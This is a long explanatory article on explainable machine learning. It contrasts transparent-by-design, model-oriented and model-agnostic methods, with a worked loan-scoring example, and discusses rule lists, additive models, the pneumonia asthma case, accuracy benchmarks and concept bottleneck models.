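# Three strategies for explaining machine learning models: transparent-by-design, model-oriented and model-agnostic

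## The three strategies and what separates them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of learned models understandable to people. Banks use learned models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and US courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A fitting procedure produces these models from data, so no author can explain why an applicant got a particular score. Researchers use three strategies to explain models. The transparent-by-design strategy is to build a model simple enough to read. The model-oriented strategy is to compute an explanation from a finished model's internals, such as its weights. The model-agnostic strategy is to work only from the outputs that the model returns for chosen inputs.

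### Models and black boxes

A model here is a function f that turns an input x into an output, which may be a score, a class such as "approve" or "refuse", or a piece of text. The input is often a list of features, which are separate facts about a case. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) also describes the learning step as a function. This function, the learner, takes a data set of past cases with their outcomes and returns f, which people then apply to new cases. An engineer can understand every line of the learner's code and still not know why f scores one applicant above another.

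Suppose a lender scores applicants on two yes/no features. Feature x1 is 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 1 if the applicant has low debt. The model that came out of the lender's past records is

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.3·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.3·x1·x2

and the lender approves any application that scores 0.6 or above. The last term is an interaction: the product x1·x2 equals 1 only when the applicant has both a stable income and low debt. There are four possible scores.

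| Stable income (x1) | Low debt (x2) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approve |

The records include a third feature, x3, which f ignores. In every past record, x3 happens to have the same value as x1, so nobody could tell the two apart from these records.

Anyone can work through this model by hand, but most of the models that people want to understand are black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the term both for functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that are proprietary. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of small calculations, tend to be too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is proprietary.

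Secrecy and complexity require different remedies. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy of COMPAS, but a neural network can remain hard to understand even when anyone can download its weights. The loan model, though simple, could also be a black box to applicants if the lender refused to show the formula.

### What counts as an explanation

Guidotti and colleagues call an explanation an "interface" between people and a decision maker, which must be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to people. These requirements conflict. A full printout of a network's weights is perfectly accurate but useless to nearly everyone, while "The bank looked at your finances" is easy to understand but gives the applicant almost no information.

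Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, include the audience in their definition of explainability, so a model is explainable only relative to the people who receive the details or reasons. They note that even a linear regression, one of the simplest models in use, may need charts before a lay audience can follow it.

Explaining a model is also different from explaining the world, as Rudin stresses. The loan formula adds points for a stable income, but studying f cannot show whether a stable income causes people to repay.

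Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular applicant with a stable income and high debt scored 0.5. A global explanation describes how the model behaves for all applicants. Someone refused a loan usually wants a local explanation, while a regulator looking for a pattern of discrimination needs something closer to a global one.

That leaves the question of whether an explanation is correct, and two words that sound alike need separating here. Many methods explain a complicated model f by fitting a simple model c that imitates it, a surrogate. Fidelity measures how well the imitation works. For a model that outputs classes, with n cases,

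accuracy of c = (number of cases where c(x) equals the true outcome) / n

fidelity of c = (number of cases where c(x) equals f(x)) / n

Both lines use the same calculation, but the second uses the model's output in place of the truth. A surrogate that closely copies an inaccurate model has high fidelity and low accuracy.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, and high fidelity does not guarantee it. Suppose the rule "approve if x3 = 1 and x2 = 1" is used as a surrogate for the loan model f. The rule matches f's decisions on all the past records, so its fidelity there is 100%. But it describes f incorrectly, because f does not use x3. For an applicant with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, f gives 0.9 and the lender approves, but the rule refuses.

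In Rudin's own, higher-stakes example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can pick up race even if the original model never uses it. Rudin claims only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, the surrogate could not establish whether it does.

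Some writers do not distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, define fidelity as agreement with the network's input-output mapping and call it arguably the most important property an explanation method can have. They then describe a method that lacks it as not "faithful". They are right that a surrogate with poor agreement cannot be trusted, but the x3 rule shows that good agreement is not enough.

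Rudin goes further and argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a surrogate that matched the original completely would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. This argument is strong against a surrogate meant to stand in for an entire model, but weaker against local explanations, because a statement about a single output can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model's behavior.

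### Two questions, three strategies

A model is transparent-by-design if a person can read its computation directly, so the computation is itself the explanation. The other two strategies are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure explains the model after it is finished. Model-oriented procedures use the model's internals, while model-agnostic procedures use only its inputs and outputs.

A short decision tree, in which each yes/no test leads to another test or an output, is transparent, and so is a linear score that adds up a few weighted features. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM are model-oriented. Both use gradients, which measure how fast a network's output changes as an input or internal value changes. LIME and TREPAN are model-agnostic. LIME fits a simple surrogate model near one input. TREPAN, introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven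 and Shavlik, 1995), grows a decision tree from a network's outputs for queried inputs.

| Strategy | Is the explanation the model's own computation? | What the separate procedure reads | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent-by-design | Yes | There is no separate procedure | Short decision tree; linear score |
| Model-oriented | No | Weights, gradients, activations or tree splits | Integrated gradients; Grad-CAM |
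| Model-agnostic | No | Inputs and outputs only | LIME; TREPAN |

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a survey of methods for medical images, makes almost the same two divisions but treats them as independent, which would give four combinations. The fourth is hard to fill because, without a separate explanation procedure, there is nothing to classify by the information it uses. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, likewise applies the second division mainly to post-hoc methods.

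The answer to the second question also determines who can use a method, since an outside auditor may have access to anything from outputs alone to every weight. Model-agnostic methods apply more widely, but Camburu warns that, because they work from outputs alone, they can pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect the model's inner workings. The x3 rule is an example, since no number of past records could have ruled it out, while reading the formula would have done so immediately.

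Some systems are hard to place. Camburu studied neural networks with a built-in module that writes a sentence justifying each prediction, and called them "self-explanatory". The module is part of the model, but the sentence is not the computation that produced the prediction. Camburu found that such a network can contradict itself, for example by writing "there is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in the image" for the same picture. Under the first question above, a text-writing module does not make a model transparent, even when it is built in.

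A method's category can also depend on how it is used. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a procedure that works only on decision trees. If the tree is a surrogate for another model, the procedure explains that model without using its internals, so it is model-agnostic, provided the surrogate's fidelity is high enough.

### Where the division comes from

The question about internals is the older of the two and comes from rule extraction, the attempt to turn a trained neural network into if-then rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first such method to 1988. By the mid-1990s there were enough methods that *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed a taxonomy. It compared them on the form and quality of their rules, the computation needed to extract those rules,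 how well the method carried over to other networks, and "translucency", a three-class measure of how far a method looks inside the network.

*Decompositional* methods extract rules from each hidden and output unit of the network separately. They use a unit's weights to find which combinations of inputs switch it on, and express those combinations as rules. They then merge the rules of all units into one set that links the network's inputs to its outputs. The search over combinations can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit.

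*Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its behaviour. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, applied the idea to support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes with a boundary. Using 914 business news articles, Diederich trained the classifier on some of them, collected its outputs for a set of articles, and trained a decision-tree learner on those outputs instead of the true labels. For a classifier that recognised one author's articles, this gave seven rules using nine words, which disagreed with the classifier on 2.3% of the articles they had been fitted to.

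A second classifier, which detected an emotion in the articles, shows how little a fidelity score can mean. The extracted rules disagreed with it on 1.7% of 120 articles. Under cross-validation, which tests the learner on articles it wasn't fitted to, disagreement rose to 13.3%, and the rules missed nearly all the positive cases. Only 8 of the 120 articles were positive. Always answering "no" would explain nothing about the classifier, yet it would have disagreed on only 6.7% of the articles, about half the rate of the extracted rules under cross-validation.

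*Eclectic* methods combine the two approaches. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, records the inputs and outputs of every unit in a network, trains a small decision tree to imitate each unit, and substitutes the trees' rules into one another, layer by layer, until only the original features remain. The learning is pedagogical in style, but it needs the activations of hidden units, so the method is model-oriented in the terms used here.

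The 1995 classes all presuppose a network that somebody has already trained. They have no place for building a readable model in the first place. Guidotti and colleagues supplied one in 2018, when they divided the field into four formal problems. With f for the model and D for a data set, these are:

- **Model explanation:** given f and D, find a comprehensible predictor c that mimics f as a whole.
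- **Outcome explanation:** given f, D and one input x, find a comprehensible account of why f gives the output f(x).
- **Inspection:** given f and D, produce a visual or textual representation of how f behaves, for instance a plot of the output as one feature varies.
- **Transparent box design:** given D alone, learn a predictor c that is comprehensible on its own.

The first three problems take the model f as input and the last does not, which separates post-hoc explanation from transparency by design. These definitions do not distinguish model-oriented from model-agnostic methods, since a procedure that receives f might examine its internals or only query it. Guidotti and colleagues add that distinction separately. They call a method generalizable if it only queries the model, and they equate this category with the older pedagogical class. They conclude that such a method is agnostic even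 if its inventors presented it for one type of model.

Later surveys made these distinctions into standard pairs of categories. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish transparent models from post-hoc techniques, and divide the techniques into those that work on any model and those made for a specific one. They also define three levels of transparency, from highest to lowest. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it, decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately, and algorithmically transparent if a person can at least analyse mathematically how it gets from input to output. A decision tree that is simulatable when small can drop to a lower level as it grows.

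The categories are more stable than the labels given to individual methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists TREPAN as model-specific, although the 2018 survey, which shares three of its authors, had marked it as generalizable. The 2021 survey also lists layer-wise relevance propagation as agnostic, while Camburu counts it among the methods that need the model's architecture. Camburu has the better case, since that method passes scores backwards through a network's layers. The labels conflict partly because "specific" can mean "published for one type of model" or "dependent on internals", and only the first describes TREPAN. It is safer to classify a method by whether it reads the model's internals.

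The names vary even more. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys to merge their terminologies in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. *GFGE* (2026) still organises methods by the same basic distinctions, but warns that hybrids can carry several labels at once. Transparent-by-design models are also called "intrinsically interpretable", "explainable-by-design" and, in *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), "glass-box". For language models, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) uses "inherent" or "ante-hoc". "Model-oriented" means the same as the more common "model-specific", but emphasises the use of the model's internals. Camburu calls the two post-hoc strategies "white-box" and "black-box" explainers. These terms can be confusing because they describe the explainer's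 access to the model, so a white-box explainer can read every weight of a neural network that is itself a black box to humans.

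## Transparent models for tables of data: scores, rules, trees and additive curves

Tabular data fit in a spreadsheet, with one row per case and one column per feature, like the lender's records. The transparent-by-design strategy has gone furthest with this kind of data because the columns usually mean something to a person before any model is built. Its models fall into a few families that differ in how they can combine the columns, and so in whether they can reproduce the loan model's interaction between income and debt.

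### Weighted sums and point scores

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

F(x) = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wp·xp

The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimize the errors on past cases. Each weight is the change in the output when its feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

No weighted sum can reproduce the loan model f, because a stable income would have to add the same amount whatever the applicant's debt. In f, it adds 0.3 for applicants with high debt (from 0.2 to 0.5) and 0.6 for applicants with low debt (from 0.3 to 0.9). If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the weighted sum with the smallest squared error is 0.125 + 0.45·x1 + 0.25·x2.

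| Stable income (x1) | Low debt (x2) | Score from f | Closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.825 |

Every score is off by 0.075, but with the cut-off at 0.6 all four decisions are still correct, so a lender who checked only the decisions would not notice the missing interaction.

Overlapping features make the weights hard to interpret. Suppose the lender adds x3, which equals x1 in every past record. Any two weights for x1 and x3 that sum to 0.45 give identical predictions on those records. The fitted weights could be 0.45 for x1 and 0 for x3, or they could be −0.15 and 0.60, in which case a stable income would seem to count against the applicant. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a similar medical example, in which the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive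 or negative depending on whether the other features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

For yes/no outcomes the usual linear model is logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−F(x)))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trains its credit models this way and cites interpretability as one reason, as Lipton notes.

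A scoring system is a linear model with few features and small whole-number weights, so that anyone can add up the points on paper. People wrote such systems by hand long before machine learning. Rudin mentions a 1928 parole model by Burgess that gave people points for being a "recent immigrant", which at least nobody could overlook. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin describes, learns the points from data. With outcomes y coded as +1 or −1, it looks for the weights between −10 and 10 that minimise

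(1/n) · Σ log(1 + exp(−yi·F(xi))) + λ · (number of non-zero weights)

The first part is the ordinary error measure of logistic regression. The second adds a penalty of λ for each feature used. Restricting the weights to whole numbers makes the problem hard, because the algorithm cannot adjust them continuously towards a solution. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression would be easier, but Rudin reports that it tends to give inaccurate models.

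One RiskSLIM model estimates whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five items. For example, two or more prior arrests add a point, as does an age at release of 18 to 24, while an age of 40 or more subtracts one. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, a total of 1 means 50.0% and a total of 2 means 73.1%. The arithmetic is easy to check, and it is also easy to see that the model is crude. Someone released at 25 rather than 24 scores a whole point lower, which can reduce the estimate from 50% to 27%.

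### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that apply in order, so that the first rule to match decides the case. Rudin's main example comes from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that learned the following list from arrest records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
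- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the whole model. CORELS finds the rule list that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists without examining each one. On the Broward County data, it found the optimal list in under a minute. That list is optimal for the training records, but this doesn't guarantee its accuracy on new defendants.

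For the loan decision, one rule is enough: "if stable income and low debt, approve; otherwise refuse". A list with two rules, "if no stable income, refuse; otherwise, if high debt, refuse; otherwise approve", makes the same decisions but has an objective value 0.01 higher. The x3 rule has the same objective value as the one-rule list because it is just as short and just as accurate on the records. If the search returns the x3 rule, the lender has a readable model that will treat some future applicants wrongly. Because the model is readable, the lender can see x3 in the rule and question why it is there.

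A rule list gets harder to read as it grows, because each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched. A reader has to keep the first nineteen rules in mind to know which cases the twentieth covers.

Decision trees arrange the tests as branches instead. The algorithm learns which feature to test at each branching point and which output to place at each end point, or leaf. The reader follows one path from top to bottom. A tree that tests income first and then debt on both sides has four leaves, with the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and so reproduces f exactly. It needs no special term for the interaction, since the effect of debt can differ on each side of the income test. If the lender wants only the decision, three leaves are enough, because the lender refuses everyone without a stable income, whatever their debt.

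Older tree algorithms such as CART, from 1984, are greedy. They choose the test that helps most at each step and never revisit earlier choices. Rudin argues that this can produce a model with 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. Newer methods apply the error-plus-size objective to whole trees, counting leaves instead of rules. The best known is GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees), which searches for a provably optimal tree on yes/no features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that explicitly optimise for small size take much longer to train, and calls the difference an "interpretability tax".

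### Additive curves and pairwise terms

Rules and trees cut a feature such as age into a few steps, and linear models force its effect onto a straight line. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve of its own and adds up the heights of the curves. The version with pairwise terms also allows some surfaces over two features at a time:

F(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

For yes/no outcomes, the logistic formula again converts the sum into a probability. The reader sees a line graph for each feature and a heat map for each pair of features, and can find any case on each one.

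In the loan example, a model with only single-feature curves still misses every score by 0.075. A yes/no feature has only two values, so its curve is just two points, and the model reduces to the earlier weighted sum. The model needs the pairwise term f12(x1, x2) to get the scores right.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is the most widely used model of this kind. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe the approach behind it, which fits the single-feature curves first and adds pairs afterwards. In outline:

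1. Start with a constant prediction, f0.
2. Take one feature, fit a very small tree on that feature alone to the residuals (the outcomes minus the current predictions), and add a small fraction of the tree to the feature's curve. Move on to the next feature, and go round all the features many times. This step-by-step correction is called boosting.
3. Hold the curves fixed and rank all pairs of features by how much of the remaining residuals each pair could explain.
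4. Add the top k pairs, fitting each surface with small trees on those two features. Cross-validation settles k.
5. Repeat the procedure on random resamples of the data and average the results, which is known as bagging. The spread between the runs gives rough error bars for each graph.
6. Shift each term so that it averages zero over the training data, and move the difference into f0.

Such a model contains hundreds of trees, but nobody has to read them. The trees that test only age, for example, add up to a single step-shaped graph of age, which the model uses to make predictions.

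On the loan data, step 2 ends at the closest weighted sum, with residuals of +0.075 for applicants who have both advantages or neither and −0.075 for the others. Among applicants with a stable income the residuals average zero, and the same goes for every other value of a single feature, so more rounds of step 2 achieve nothing. A small tree on the pair fits the residuals exactly. After step 6 the model is

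F = 0.475 ± 0.225 (income) ± 0.125 (debt) ± 0.075 (pair)

where the first two signs are plus for an applicant with the advantage in question, and the third is plus if x1 and x2 are equal. An applicant with a stable income and high debt gets 0.475 + 0.225 − 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.5, as before.

This is the same function as the original formula, but its terms take different values. In the original, the interaction gives 0.3 to applicants with both advantages and nothing to anyone else. In the centred version, an applicant with neither advantage also gains 0.075 from it. The original measures contributions relative to an applicant with nothing in their favour, while the centred version measures them relative to the average applicant. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) is right that EBMs explain single predictions exactly, but the numbers in those explanations still depend on the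 choice of reference point.

Additive models have three weaknesses. First, the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of features, and 46 features make 1,035 pairs. Second, pairs can't capture effects that involve three or more features at once, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies data dominated by such high-order interactions as where additive models lose accuracy. Third, the graphs can be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces EBMs learn have such irregular contours and sharp local jumps that practitioners cannot meaningfully check them against what they know. Koike's alternative allows each pair only one smooth hill or valley, which is far easier to read but somewhat less accurate.

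### Lipton's three tests

The models called "interpretable" here range from a five-line score to a thousand heat maps. Lipton proposed three tests that distinguish the meanings of the word. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the same names for their levels of transparency, but Lipton's third test is about training, not about how the finished model computes.

**Simulatability.** The four-leaf loan tree and the CORELS list both meet this standard because a person can work through either in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity hardly matters for large models. Rudin cites a classic psychology estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two.

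An additive model with clear features is decomposable because each curve makes sense by itself, even if there are too many curves to take in at once.

**Algorithmic transparency.** A model has this property if people understand its training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for instance that it will reach a unique solution. Linear models generally have this property and deep neural networks don't, although the duplicate feature x3 shows that a linear model's solution may not be unique.

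These tests make it hard to call any whole family of models readable. A balanced binary decision tree with 4,096 leaves needs only 12 checks for each prediction, so a person can easily follow one applicant's path. Understanding how the tree treats applicants in general would mean reading all 4,096 paths. The tree therefore offers a local explanation but no usable global one. Lipton noticed this difference and suggested that simulatability might need two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the work behind a single prediction.

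A linear model can also be hard to interpret because its inputs have no clear meaning. Suppose a lender compresses two hundred columns into ten numerical mixtures and fits a weighted sum to them. The sum is short and the mathematics of its training is well understood, but an applicant learns nothing from a weight of 0.7 on "mixture 4" because nobody can say what mixture 4 is. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

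Caruana and colleagues built a model that is a borderline case of transparency. It predicts whether a hospital patient will return within 30 days, using 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, which is too many for anyone to simulate. But each term has a graph, and the terms can be sorted by how much risk they add for a given patient. For one high-risk patient, the top factors were 40 inpatient visits in total and 19 in the past year. Usually fewer than a hundred terms matter for any one patient, which is a lot to read but possible for a doctor with a reason to look.

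### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a US project of the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The idea was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing.)

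The team also tried a rule learner, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma raises this risk, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used this rule to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthmatics home.

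The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by dropping the asthma feature, but they worried about faults they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The team used logistic regression instead, in which they could correct the asthma fault by changing one weight.

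Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The asthma effect appeared again, this time as a graph that an expert could delete or redraw. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, two similar effects that the original team had missed. An odd flat stretch in the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently treated those values as normal and entered 0.

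Accuracy tests would not have caught this, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so an accurate model would associate asthma with lower risk. Finding the problem required a readable model and a person who knew some medicine. The asthma effect was also easy to spot because it is large and contradicts common knowledge. A misleading curve for an obscure blood value might go unnoticed for years. Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole effect either, because other features correlated with asthma may account for part of it.

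### Does readability cost accuracy?

The 2015 model avoided the loss of accuracy that came with the safe choice in the 1990s study. On the pneumonia data it had an AUC of 0.857, ahead of random forests (averages of many trees) at 0.846 and logistic regression at 0.843. On the readmission data its AUC was 0.783, level with LogitBoost, a boosted-tree method.

Rudin argues that this is normal, and calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate when the data are structured and the features meaningful. Rudin's main example is the CORELS list above. On the Broward County data, its rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin adds that longer questionnaires are more likely to contain typing errors. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries contain at least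 one mistake, compared with 3% of those with three entries.

The comparison counts strongly against COMPAS, but it is limited evidence about machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, so the comparison is between a small learned model and a large hand-made one. Rudin cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest no better than readable ones. A 2018 credit-scoring challenge run by FICO is also more relevant. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model still won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.

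Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results, based on what is called the Rashomon set. This is the set of all models whose error is within some small margin ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

More than one model usually fits a finite data set well. Neural networks, random forests and support vector machines often perform about equally well on the same table even though they compute quite different functions, which suggests that the Rashomon set (the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one) is large. The argument is that a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one.

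The loan records illustrate the first half of this argument, since the rule with x1 and the rule with x3 are both in the set. The second half is less certain, because even an enormous set can contain only complicated models that differ in small details. When data are plentiful and the outcome depends on intricate combinations of features, the simple models may all fall outside the margin. Rudin qualifies the argument with "probably" and treats it as a theory to test.

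The older evidence on predictive performance is favourable to simple models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the stronger claim that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data.

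Newer benchmarks don't support the stronger version. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 of 1,053 data sets as real prediction tasks of small to medium size. It tuned the models thoroughly where possible and rated the results with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. It also measured how much lower the error of the best method on each data set was than each model's error, on average.

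| Model (tuned, several versions combined) | Readable parts? | Elo | Error reduction achieved by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | No | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1489 | 7.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 919 | 30.6% |

The 240-point gap between LightGBM and the EBM means that LightGBM should win on about four data sets out of five, though the EBM's errors are only about 7% larger, based on a rough conversion of the last column. Plain linear models are much further behind. The table also slightly overstates the EBM's performance, since its entry combines several EBMs and a reader would prefer to have one. Without that combining step, its rating is 1236.

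Leading researchers have since moved on to tabular foundation models, neural networks pre-trained on many tables and then applied to a new one without further fitting. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a copy of the TabArena leaderboard from June 2026, lists TabPFN-3 as the best single model with 1673 points, compared with 1433 for LightGBM and 1272 for the EBM. People who care mainly about accuracy can no longer easily dismiss a lead of about 400 points over the EBM.

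Results vary widely between data sets, perhaps because features interact more in some than in others, as income and debt do in the loan example. On a data set of bicycle rentals, Koike measured an error of 99.8 for an EBM restricted to single-feature curves and 49.4 for one with pairwise terms. On the three classification tasks in the same study, the pairwise terms made almost no difference. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tries a compromise in which a feature can have different curves under different conditions. A lender could, for example, use one income curve for applicants with high debt and another for those with low debt. Across 24 data sets, this approach closed a median of 37% of the regression gap and 31% of the classification gap between plain additive models and XGBoost, another boosted-tree method.

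The evidence on sparse trees is less complete. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs performed best at predicting numbers. They also had a slight lead at predicting classes, but most of the other methods, including GOSDT, performed too similarly to rank. The study did not compare optimal trees with boosted trees, so it does not measure how much accuracy an optimal tree loses, and TabArena does not include sparse trees.

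Rudin objects to benchmarks in general because they keep the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The large gains came from reading a model, noticing that something was wrong with the data, fixing it and fitting again. Erickson and colleagues leave out this kind of reworking, so their ratings cannot refute Rudin's claim. But the argument works best for teams with the time and expertise to repeat this process, and such a team could still use a readable model to clean up the data and a black box for the final predictions.

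The benchmarks show that readable models for tables often lose little accuracy, and sometimes none, but can lose a lot on tables with many interactions between features. The readable models that come closest to the accuracy of black boxes do not pass Lipton's strictest test. An EBM with fifty graphs is decomposable, so a person can check it piece by piece, but nobody can run it in their head as they can the CORELS list.

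These models depend on columns that are meaningful on their own. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, object that readable models are limited on text and images. Rudin partly agrees, since deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and a model that uses only a few pixels makes no sense. An additive model of photographs would need a curve for the brightness of each pixel, and those curves would be useless if the object in the photograph moved slightly. Rudin proposes putting the readable structure inside the neural network.

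## Neural networks and language models built to be readable

A network with a readable structure still has millions of weights that nobody can read, so researchers need a test for whether the structure makes the network transparent. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey led from Peking University. The readable components must lie on the path of computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. Even a built-in module that writes justifications fails if deleting its justification leaves the prediction unchanged.

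Neurons in an ordinary network can also pass the test, since every neuron lies on the path and changing one often changes the output, but this doesn't tell anyone what a neuron stands for. Designers therefore also constrain the network so that some part of it has a meaning people can check.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A network g estimates concepts that people have named in advance, and a second function f computes the output from those estimates alone:

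input x → concept estimates ĉ = g(x) → output y = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2020, made f a weighted sum, so anyone can read off how much each concept adds. Training needs a label for every concept in every case, as well as the outcome, and typically minimises

(error of y) + λ · (error of ĉ)

where λ sets how much the concepts count.

If the lender's applicants send in scanned bank statements instead of filling in a form, the network g can estimate "stable income" and "low debt" from the scans, and the loan formula can calculate a score from those estimates. If g returns 0.9 for stable income and 0.8 for low debt, the score is 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.08 + 0.216 = 0.766, and the lender approves the loan. A loan officer who knows that the applicant has large debts can set the low-debt estimate to 0. The score then falls to 0.47, and the lender refuses. Being able to make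 such corrections, called interventions, is the design's main practical advantage.

The network g is still a black box. A reader can see that the model refused an applicant because of high debt, but not how g computed from the scan that the debt was high.

A less obvious weakness is concept leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond what its name describes. For an applicant whose debt is certainly low, the score is 0.3 + 0.6·x1, and the lender approves once x1 reaches 0.5. If people from some neighbourhoods repay more often, training can lead g to return x1 = 0.52 instead of 0.48 for borderline incomes from those neighbourhoods. The applicant's score then rises from 0.588 to 0.612, which turns a refusal into an approval, although the explanation still lists only income and debt.

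*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, attributes this problem to an incomplete label on the concept score. The arithmetic of the explanation is correct, since changing the score has exactly the effect that the formula predicts.

Interventions can expose leakage. If the concept scores mean what their names suggest, replacing wrong scores with the true values should improve the predictions. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that on PBC, a set of blood cell images, standard concept bottlenecks classified accurately, but intervening on their concepts was ineffective. One remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Rounding removes small adjustments to the scores, but g can still leak information by flipping a borderline concept, and the model loses any accuracy it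 gained from the leak.

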